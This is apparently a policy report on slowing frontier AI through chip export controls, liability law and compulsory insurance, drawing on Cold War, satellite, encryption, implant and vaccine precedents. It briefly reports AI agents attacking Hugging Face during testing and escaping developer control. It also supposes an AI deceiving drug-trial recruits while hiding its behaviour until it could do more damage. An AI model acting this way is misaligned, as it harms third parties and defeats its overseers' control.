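| After the limits on renting | The gap widens within a year or so | A brief setback, then more training on Chinese chips |

McGuire forecasts that China will fall further behind on chips, from 5% of Nvidia's output to 2%, even as Huawei improves. Huawei's chips are particularly weak for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on them, then gone back to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's for inference.

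The evidence that Chinese models are more efficient is mixed. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the ECI after 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released three months earlier, scored about 140 after 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model scored somewhat higher with somewhat less compute, but OpenAI also built an efficient small model without facing a chip shortage. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models, some of which are probably smaller. NIST found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, but a low price can reflect a thin profit margin as well as good engineering.

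A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether the controls slowed China's AI. Epoch AI's record of the gap begins in 2023, after the first controls took effect, and for most of the time since, Chinese companies could buy the H800 or the H20, or rent better chips abroad. A seven-month gap might have existed without controls, because American companies had a head start and more money.

Comparing Chinese companies with one another would better show whether the controls cause their lag. Some, such as ByteDance, have rented many chips in Southeast Asia, while others depend on chips in China. If the controls cause the lag, the companies that lose their rented chips in February 2027 should fall behind the rest over the following months. To test that, researchers would need to know how many chips of each type every company used, at home and abroad. Licence applications under the new rule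 will give the US government part of that information for the first time.

### Does slowing China slow the frontier?

Chip export controls have not directly slowed frontier AI. Every model at the frontier of the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, so slowing China did not change the highest score. The controls may even have raised it slightly. TSMC and the makers of HBM could not meet demand for most of this period, so the chips Nvidia could not sell in China went to other buyers, often American developers.

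A lead can give the leader room to slow down. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. If American companies halved their pace from 14 points a year to 7 while China continued at 14, China would catch up in about 14 months.

But China would probably slow down too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models for research. If half of China's progress depended on American progress and slowed with it, China would gain 10.5 points a year instead of 14 and would take 27 months to catch up.

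Tighter chip controls affect the part of China's AI progress that is homegrown. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capability, at least if labour slows with it. If American companies halved their pace while controls halved the growth of Chinese compute, the American lead would last indefinitely. Smuggled and rented chips therefore matter more during an American slowdown than before it, because each one shortens the time available. tilmanr and Schaeffer prioritise distillation, which they consider important and relatively easy to fix.

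Even if nobody slows down, a wider gap gives defenders more time to repair the flaws that an open-weight model could exploit once it matches Mythos. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so anyone can use the models for an attack and no company can withdraw them.

It is unclear whether American politicians would use the lead from export controls to slow down AI development. The Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both support the controls but would use the resulting lead in opposite ways. At Huang's hearing, Scott said, "Sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren wanted both to keep chips from China's military and to "rein in unlimited development" of AI at home.

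## What did earlier export controls achieve?

In four earlier cases, US export controls made a product harder to get, usually for several years. The Soviet Union fell furthest behind, but its own economy probably held it back more than the controls did. India built a substitute, satellite buyers turned to Europe, and encryption software spread abroad despite the rules.

### CoCom and Soviet computers

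From 1949 until the early 1990s, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Its lists covered computers, chips and advanced machine tools. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, reports that CoCom was not based on a treaty and that, of its 17 members, only the United States controlled the resale of its goods by foreign buyers.

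The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the Soviet lag by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. The Soviets were three to five years behind in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. They were further behind in quantity. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

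The CIA blamed the Soviet lag on domestic causes. Central planners could not react when a design changed, secrecy led engineers to repeat each other's work, and managers gained little by taking risks. The agency did not list export controls as a cause. According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, a CIA report a year later estimated that the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind and called the controls only "possibly" a factor.

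The best evidence for this explanation comes from technology the Soviets did buy. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a durable type with military uses. The factory was rated to produce 180 million bits in 18 months but produced fewer than 8 million, because Soviet metals were too poor. Merton adds that Xerox sold the Soviets 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand.

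The controls may still have mattered. The CIA expected that another foreign factory or detailed production know-how could temporarily close a particular gap, so refusing to sell these probably kept some gaps open. Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* argues that Western controls and the Soviet response to them together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected.

Evasion was common. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes spying, false export papers and resale through third countries. Between 1976 and 1980 Soviet agents met more than 3,500 requests for Western equipment and documents, and the Soviets estimated that about 70% of what they obtained was export-controlled. Even so, the United States led in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. Soviet agencies also wasted some of what they got by competing for it. Galeev and Sastry found a truck factory,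 military plants, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

CoCom cost Western companies sales in a large market, and that gave some of them a reason to cheat.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In 1981 a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB arranged to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, for $17.4 million. Each could move its cutting tools along nine axes at once, which is useful for shaping quiet submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers to control them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains that CoCom banned machines with three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government it was exporting a simpler, two-axis model. The company sold four more machines, with five axes, in 1983.

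When the sale became public in 1987, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company.

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Merton traces one popular figure, $30 billion, mainly to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company argued that the Soviets already had similar French equipment. If so, the sale made less difference than US officials feared.

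### India's own supercomputer

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. US officials worried that it would also help India design nuclear weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India*. The United States refused to sell the machine India wanted, but later allowed the sale of a less powerful Cray and barred its use for space or nuclear research.

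In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a machine with a peak speed above a billion calculations a second. C-DAC delivered its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991, according to its *Supercomputing in India*. The machine linked many cheap British processors, called transputers, so it did not need a single very fast one. The project cost 370 million rupees, while one advanced Cray cost up to 300 million, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993).

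PARAM was less useful than a Cray despite its high peak speed, because programmers had to divide each problem among many processors. N. Vittal, a former head of India's electronics department, warned of "a big shadow between potential and full realisation." India's nuclear and defence researchers also built their own supercomputers, as Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports. The refusal delayed India by several years and cost it some money, but it also created an Indian industry. C-DAC sold 30 PARAMs in the years after 1991, four of them abroad.

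Americans disagreed about the result. When a later Cray sale to India fell through, Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called it a "horror story" for American business. The arms control campaigner Gary Milhollin instead judged the policy by how hard it made things for India. He thought it had succeeded precisely because India had been forced to build its own machine, according to *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

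### Satellites without American parts

In the 1990s two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, helped a Chinese company find out why its rockets had failed. Congress feared that the advice would improve China's missiles. In March 1999 it moved commercial satellites to the munitions list, which put them under the State Department's arms export rules, known as ITAR.

Chinese operators then stopped buying satellites covered by US export rules and chose European ones, according to The Space Review. In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched the first in 2005.

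American satellite makers also lost business. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) cites a fall in the US share of satellite manufacturing from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review gives a fall from 83% to 50%, and Merton gives one from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. In a US government survey, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about 17% of their foreign sales.

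Hoffner doubts that the rule caused most of the decline. The telecommunications bust of 2000–01 bankrupted several satellite companies and cancelled large projects. Satellites had also been under ITAR for most of the period from 1976 to 1996, when American companies dominated the market.

Timing is also a problem, because industry statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. A 2001 study, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, attributed most of a 30-point fall in the US share during 2000 to the controls. If the study used launch-year revenue, customers had ordered most of the satellites counted in 2000 before the rule took effect.

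The loss of market share was also temporary. Hoffner puts the US share at 69% in 2013, when ITAR still applied. Two years earlier, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, had said the lost share was gone for good, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). By 2013, the company that had taken over Alcatel's satellite business had dropped its ITAR-free line, and investigators had found controlled American parts in its best-selling model.

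Sales moved abroad much more than American companies' work did. In a later government survey, about a fifth of companies said the controls had encouraged foreign rivals to offer ITAR-free products, but fewer than 2% had moved production or research abroad.

In 2014 the government returned commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's milder rules but kept the ban on selling them to China. Hoffner thinks it is unclear how much the controls have slowed China's space programme.

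### Encryption in a book

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The United States treated encryption as a munition, and in 1992 it agreed to quick export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). A 56-bit key would take the same computer 65,536 (2^16) times as long, or more than 5,000 years.

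Foreign companies sold strong encryption that US controls stopped American companies from exporting. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. A group that opposed the controls helped pay for the survey, and a count of products does not measure sales. A 1996 US government study found that American software still dominated world markets. But the German company Brokat won half of Europe's internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

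The rules also failed to contain the code itself. In 1997, activists bought the source code of Pretty Good Privacy, an American email encryption program, as a 12-volume, 6,000-page printed book. The export rules did not cover books, so the activists took it to Norway and scanned it. By then somebody had already put a copy of the program on a Dutch server, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.

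Export controls on encryption slowed its use, including in the United States. Diffie and Landau, who worked for the computer maker Sun, explain that American companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of each product. Many therefore sold the weaker, exportable version at home too.

The government loosened the limits in steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that from 1996 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way to recover the keys, and that the government dropped this condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to all but seven countries, after a technical review. By then online commerce needed strong encryption, and a federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that the limits on publishing source code violated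 free speech, though it later withdrew the ruling. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners, and the United States followed in July.

### Few suppliers, willing allies and a physical product

Three conditions explain much of the difference between these cases. A control is harder to escape if there are few suppliers, if their governments act together, and if the product is a physical object rather than something people can copy.

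| Product | Suppliers | Allies joined? | Physical or copyable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and machine tools for the Soviet bloc | Few | Mostly, with leaks | Physical |
| Supercomputers for India | Few for whole machines, more for processors | Not on processors | Physical |
| Commercial satellites | Several | No | Physical |
| Strong encryption | Hundreds | Partly, until 2000 | Copyable |
| Advanced AI chips | Very few | Partly | Physical, but rentable from abroad |
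| Closed frontier models | Few | No joint controls | Copyable if stolen |
| Models with downloadable weights | Several | No joint controls | Copyable |

AI chips meet the first condition better than any of the older products, because nearly all the best chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. The chips only partly meet the second condition. Dutch and Japanese controls help, but Galeev and Sastry think trade disputes and business with China weaken the alliance.

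Chips are physical, but they are much easier to smuggle than a 220-tonne milling machine. But a few milling machines could equip a propeller factory, while a frontier developer needs thousands of chips and has to replace them as better ones appear. A developer can also link many weaker processors, as India did and Huawei does.

China is also a stronger opponent than the Soviet Union was. Galeev and Sastry point out that it sells technology worldwide, recruits engineers from companies such as TSMC and ASML, and can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals. If domestic weakness caused most of the Soviet lag, similar controls should have less effect on China.

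AI models meet only the first condition, and only at the frontier. Few companies can train a leading model, but the finished model is a file. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, small enough for a single hard drive. Export rules cannot recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, just as they could not recall Pretty Good Privacy.

A company that keeps its weights secret has more control, because it sells the model's answers and can cut off a customer. But a rival can still train its own model on the answers it has already collected. An export rule also wouldn't stop someone from stealing the weights, because it only restricts sales. The National Academies gave the same reason why export controls could not prevent Soviet spying.

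## Does liability slow risky innovation?

Lawsuits have stopped some products and driven away suppliers, but moderate liability seems to be associated with more research. Unlike a licence, liability lets developers decide how fast to go, knowing that a court may later make them pay for harm. It can also cover harm that happens before release. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A rule on public release would not have applied, but people can still sue over the attack.

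### Why a company might wait

Take an invented company with a finished model that will earn $40 million a month. There is a 4% chance that the model causes an accident costing other people $5 billion. Each month of extra testing halves that chance. If the company must pay for all the harm, its costs look like this:

| Months of delay | Chance of accident | Expected damages | Profit given up | Total cost |
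|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| 1 | 2% | $100 million | $40 million | $140 million |
| 2 | 1% | $50 million | $80 million | $130 million |
| 3 | 0.5% | $25 million | $120 million | $145 million |

Two months is the cheapest delay. Without liability, the company would lose money by waiting at all.

That example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court considered one month of testing reasonable, the company would test for one month, launch, and owe nothing if the remaining 2% risk led to harm. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that harm, so it might also do less of a dangerous activity, or none.

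The difference matters for frontier AI because nobody has settled what reasonable care involves. A developer that ran the same tests as its competitors could escape a negligence claim even if the tests were poor.

### Harm that no company can pay for

If the company in the example owns only $1 billion, an accident would bankrupt it, but it could not lose more than that. Its expected damages at launch fall from $200 million to $40 million. A month of testing would save it only $20 million and cost it $40 million in profit, so it launches at once. With these numbers, a company needs more than $2 billion for one month of testing to be worthwhile, and more than $4 billion for two.

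A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care and engages too much in risky activities. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Lawmakers often respond by requiring insurance.

The largest AI companies could pay for a $5 billion accident, but not for a disaster that killed a million people, which would come to $10 trillion at $10 million a death. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters, so ordinary damages leave out most of the risk.

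### Punishing near misses

Weil, a law professor, would have courts punish companies for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In one example, an AI system recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving them. The patients can sue over their injuries, but the developer also took the risk that the system would hide its behaviour until it could do far more damage. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that ordinary damages are inadequate in such a case because they only compensate the people who were hurt.

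Weil would add punitive damages to cover the risk of the disaster that did not happen. A simple version of the calculation is

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × its cost) ÷ chance of a near miss

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. If the same fault has a 1 in 100 chance of showing up first as a near miss, the punitive damages would be $10 billion, which makes the company's expected payment $100 million, the full value of the risk. If the near miss did $10 million of harm, ordinary damages alone would make the expected payment just $100,000.

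The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If the injured patients' experts persuaded the court that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, the damages would rise to $100 billion. American law is also an obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the ratio in this example is a thousand to one. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and limits punitive damages.

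Critics also worry that companies would train away embarrassing small failures and leave a dangerous fault in place. Weil accepts this in a reply to a reader and would base damages on how closely reducing the small harm is linked to reducing the large risk. A company would then owe the most for failures whose real fix also makes catastrophe less likely. But to set damages this way, a court would need to understand the model's faults better than many developers do today.

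The innovation objection applies to strict liability more generally. LawAI, a research institute, published a reply that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model whose benefits exceed its harm should still be profitable. This assumes that developers receive most of the benefits. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits and $3 billion in harm, but earns its developer only $2 billion. Under full strict liability, the developer would not release it, and society would miss out on $7 billion in net benefits. This could happen with a scientific model that helps many laboratories.

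Legal scholars also disagree about how much to rely on the courts. In Lawfare, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that injury lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability most directly addresses the basic problem that developers impose risks on people who have no say.

### What AI developers can already be sued for

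The frontier AI laws in California and New York penalize violations of their own rules, but according to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* they mostly leave liability for harm unchanged. Injured people therefore rely on older law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes how the court in Garcia v. Character.AI, a case about a chatbot, let a product liability claim go ahead. Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own.

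In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system had caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. After the recent incidents with AI agents, some politicians want to try again. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of them, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Europe's revised product liability directive fills some of those gaps by treating software as a product.

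In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed much the same in the AI LEAD Act (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Later proposals focus on people who never chose to use the AI system that harmed them. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for these third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). One clause of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its sponsors describe the act as a floor that states can build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

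The most far-reaching proposal is a model bill for states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI. The bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so a victim would not have to show that the AI model had a defect. It would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability to someone else, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury.

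| Measure | What it changes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Easier proof that AI caused harm | Withdrawn |
| Revised EU product liability directive | Software counts as a product | Applies from 9 December |
| California's AB 316 | No defence that the AI acted on its own | In force |
| AI LEAD Act | AI systems count as products | Introduced in September 2025 |
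| CLAIM Act | Easier for third parties to sue | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Liability for unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Strict liability for catastrophes | Model text for states |

A Senate draft takes the negligence approach. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give developers a duty of care to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, but would also override state AI laws.

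### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling the company's practices a public nuisance and accusing it of misleading the public about safety. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI responded that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

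The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, less than some OpenAI researchers spend on coding agents in a month. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The size of the penalty is therefore very hard to predict, which makes it a poor guide to how much care the company should take.

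Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change practices could slow development more directly than a fine. The court could, for example, make permanent the kind of restrictions OpenAI put on its research clusters in July.

Many of the other suits concern chatbots and their users, not the risks that lead people to propose slowing frontier AI. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). By November at least eight states were suing over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. These cases may change how ChatGPT responds to teenagers without affecting how fast OpenAI trains its next model.

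### More research at first, then less

Liability raises the cost of a dangerous product, but it also makes a safer replacement more valuable. Research can therefore rise or fall.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compares large American manufacturers in the 1980s, measuring their risk by what they paid for liability insurance. Research spending rose with liability costs when those costs were low to moderate, but fell as they rose further at very high levels. For the average company in the sample, liability was associated with a 15% higher ratio of research spending to sales.

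This comparison of companies at one time can't establish cause. Companies that do a lot of research may sell newer and riskier products, and so pay more for insurance. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later studied changes in the law, and found that American states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice then had fewer medical device patents than other states. Doctors who were less afraid of being sued presumably had less reason to buy safer devices.

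High liability costs can drive a small product off the market. Viscusi gives the example of the Copper-7, a contraceptive device with annual sales of $11 million. In one year its maker spent $1.5 million successfully defending four lawsuits, then stopped selling it.

### Five cents' worth of plastic

The clearest case of lawsuits reducing innovation began with Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Its implants started to break up inside patients, and the company went bankrupt in June 1990. Vitek could not pay, so the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant.

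DuPont, which supplied material for jaw implants, faced 651 lawsuits over them and won every one that went to trial. The litigation still took ten years and cost DuPont more than $40 million, while its total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Silicone makers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

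*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses a simple model to explain why a supplier would leave a market altogether. Suppose the most that each buyer would pay for a material varies evenly from zero to $1. If each unit brings the supplier an expected liability cost of l dollars, its most profitable price is (1 + l)/2. With no liability, it charges 50 cents and half the buyers purchase. At a liability cost of 40 cents, it charges 70 cents and only 30% purchase. If the liability cost is above $1, no price is profitable, so the supplier leaves.

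Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had problems of their own. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which had easier access to foreign suppliers, so a loss of trust among patients is less likely to explain the decline. The suppliers' own research on plastics did not fall, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

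In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making an implant. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later. The evidence for the recovery is weaker than the evidence for the fall, but the episode suggests that liability severely slowed innovation for about a decade in products that had nothing wrong with them. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year.

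They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, because harm is hard to predict and many start-ups would go bankrupt before they could pay damages. A victim might then sue the company that supplied the underlying model or rented out the chips. Frontier companies earn far more from AI than DuPont did from implants, so they are unlikely to abandon it. But they could refuse to serve customers in medicine or robotics, which would slow the use of AI more than the development of frontier models.

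### Products wait while research continues

When victims sue the maker itself, the damage to innovation seems to be narrower. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Other companies' applications in that category also fell, but by less. Applications in other categories did not fall, and the defendants' applications recovered soon after the case ended.

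A simple comparison could mislead, because a failing technology might cause both the lawsuits and the lack of new products. So the study also tested its finding using two obstacles to lawsuits. The FDA had kept some injury reports in a database the public could not search, which made lawsuits over those devices less likely. In 2008 the Supreme Court protected devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state claims. Both tests supported the original finding.

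Patents did not decline during the lawsuits, so the companies apparently continued their research but delayed the products. They may have done so partly because a redesign can look like an admission that the old version was defective, so lawyers advise caution. An AI company being sued might delay its next release for the same reason while its researchers used the unreleased model.

The devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were less often associated with deaths and injuries than earlier ones, and more of the patents concerned safety. This is the best evidence that liability can steer research towards safety. However, companies in that industry can usually tell which part failed, while AI developers often can't.

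### Small aircraft and old claims

American companies delivered 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits for the decline. Light aircraft can fly for decades, and a manufacturer could be sued over any it had ever sold. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986.

In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna built a new factory and started making piston-engined planes again. The industry's deliveries reached about 2,800 in 2000, three times the 1994 figure but less than a sixth of the peak.

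Lawsuits can't explain the whole decline. Deliveries had already fallen by about three-quarters by 1982, during a recession with very high interest rates, and buyers could choose from a large stock of used planes. The recovery also coincided with the economic boom of the 1990s. Cessna's return is fairly good evidence that liability had kept one product off the market, but delivery totals are a poor measure of how much liability reduced the industry's output.

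Removing manufacturers' liability did not obviously make flying more dangerous. Economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that planes became less likely to crash once they were more than 18 years old, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

An AI developer that publishes a model's weights can also face claims long afterward, since it cannot recall the copies. Strict liability might therefore discourage open release well before it slowed companies that keep their models on their own servers.

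### Vaccines and the compensation scheme

In the early 1980s, parents claimed that the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had caused brain damage in their children. Later research gave little support to the claim. Lawsuits over the vaccine rose from one in 1979 to 255 in 1986. In 1984 two of the three American companies selling it stopped, at least temporarily, and health officials had to postpone booster doses. By 1986 a dose cost about $11, of which $8 was to cover liability.

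Congress passed a compensation scheme that year, which began operating in 1988. A small tax on each dose pays for it. Families apply to a special federal court and do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. If a listed injury appears within a set time after the vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Families must use the scheme before they can sue the manufacturer.

Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* found that three policies of this period were together associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials for new vaccines. One removed liability, and the other two increased demand by recommending hepatitis B vaccination for all infants and by having Medicare pay for flu vaccination. People sometimes wrongly cite the whole increase as the effect of removing liability. The increase shows that vaccine companies respond strongly to expected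 profits, which is consistent with liability having held them back but does not measure by how much.

The scheme works because vaccines have limited side effects and a regulator approves them first. Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* that exempting companies from liability can be efficient where an agency already checks safety, but may do harm where none does. Frontier AI models do not yet need an agency's approval, so the case for a similar exemption is weak.

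### Before the first disaster

Liability could slow a company before anything goes wrong, if the company expects to pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents this as liability's main attraction. The implant suppliers, however, sold to implant makers for 30 years, relying on legal protections they thought were sufficient, and withdrew only after Vitek failed. The vaccine and aircraft makers also left after lawsuits had become common. Companies judge their legal risk largely from past cases, which don't exist for a new kind of harm.

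Courts are also slow compared with AI development. The average device lawsuit takes seven years, nearly twice the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI restricted its research within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, four months before California sued. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to that decision, but so may embarrassment over the attack and the danger itself.

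Weil's proposal depends on near misses like that attack. A court could punish it, and other companies would see how much a similar failure could cost them. But Weil concedes that liability deters large disasters only if smaller ones of the same type are likely to come first. If an AI system behaved well until it could cause a catastrophe, nobody would have a reason to sue until it was too late, and its developer would have no earlier verdicts to learn from.

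## Can compulsory insurance act as a brake?

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for a possible accident in advance rather than after a court ruling. A company without an insurer could not legally launch. The premium would make risky plans more expensive, and the insurer could inspect the company and demand changes before agreeing to cover it. The effect depends on how much cover the law requires, whether anyone will sell it, and whether a company may insure itself.

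The hypothetical company described earlier owns $1 billion and has a model with a 4% chance of causing a $5 billion accident. Without insurance, it launches immediately because bankruptcy limits its losses. If it must insure the full $5 billion, a premium equal to the expected damages is $200 million if it launches immediately and $50 million if it tests for two months first. Waiting saves $150 million in premiums and costs $80 million in profit, so the company waits.

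This works only if the insurer can see the testing and charges less because of it. If the price were a flat $200 million, the company would again launch at once. It would also have less reason to be careful, because the insurer would pay for any accident, a problem economists call moral hazard.

### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, to cover their costs, profits and bad years. They typically aim to pay out 40–60% of premiums, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* A simple version of the price is

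premium = yearly chance of loss × size of loss ÷ share of premiums paid out

If insurers pay out half of what they collect in premiums, cover for a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss costs $20 million a year. Car insurers know the chance of a crash from the records of millions of drivers, but nobody has such records for AI disasters. A few more years without a disaster would hardly help insurers estimate the risk. The table shows prices for $20 billion of cover, which Trout considers about the most that commercial insurers could provide to one company.

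| Yearly chance of a $20 billion loss | Premium | Chance that five developers go ten years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $400 million | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $40 million | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4 million | 99.5% |

Ten quiet years would be unsurprising in every row, yet the premiums differ a hundredfold.

Correlated losses are harder still to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies of $1 billion, each with a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will almost never face more than five in a year, so $5 billion in reserve is enough. If all 100 customers use the same model and one fault makes them all claim at once, it needs $100 billion. The average yearly loss is the same, but if investors want a 10% return on the reserve, each premium rises by $5 million in the first case and $100 million in the second.

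Insurers told Trout they would charge frontier developers roughly 6–10% of the maximum payout each year for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. By the formula above, that implies a 3–5% yearly chance of a full claim, though part of the price probably reflects insurers' uncertainty about the risk. Trout expects insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million.

### What insurers covered in 2026

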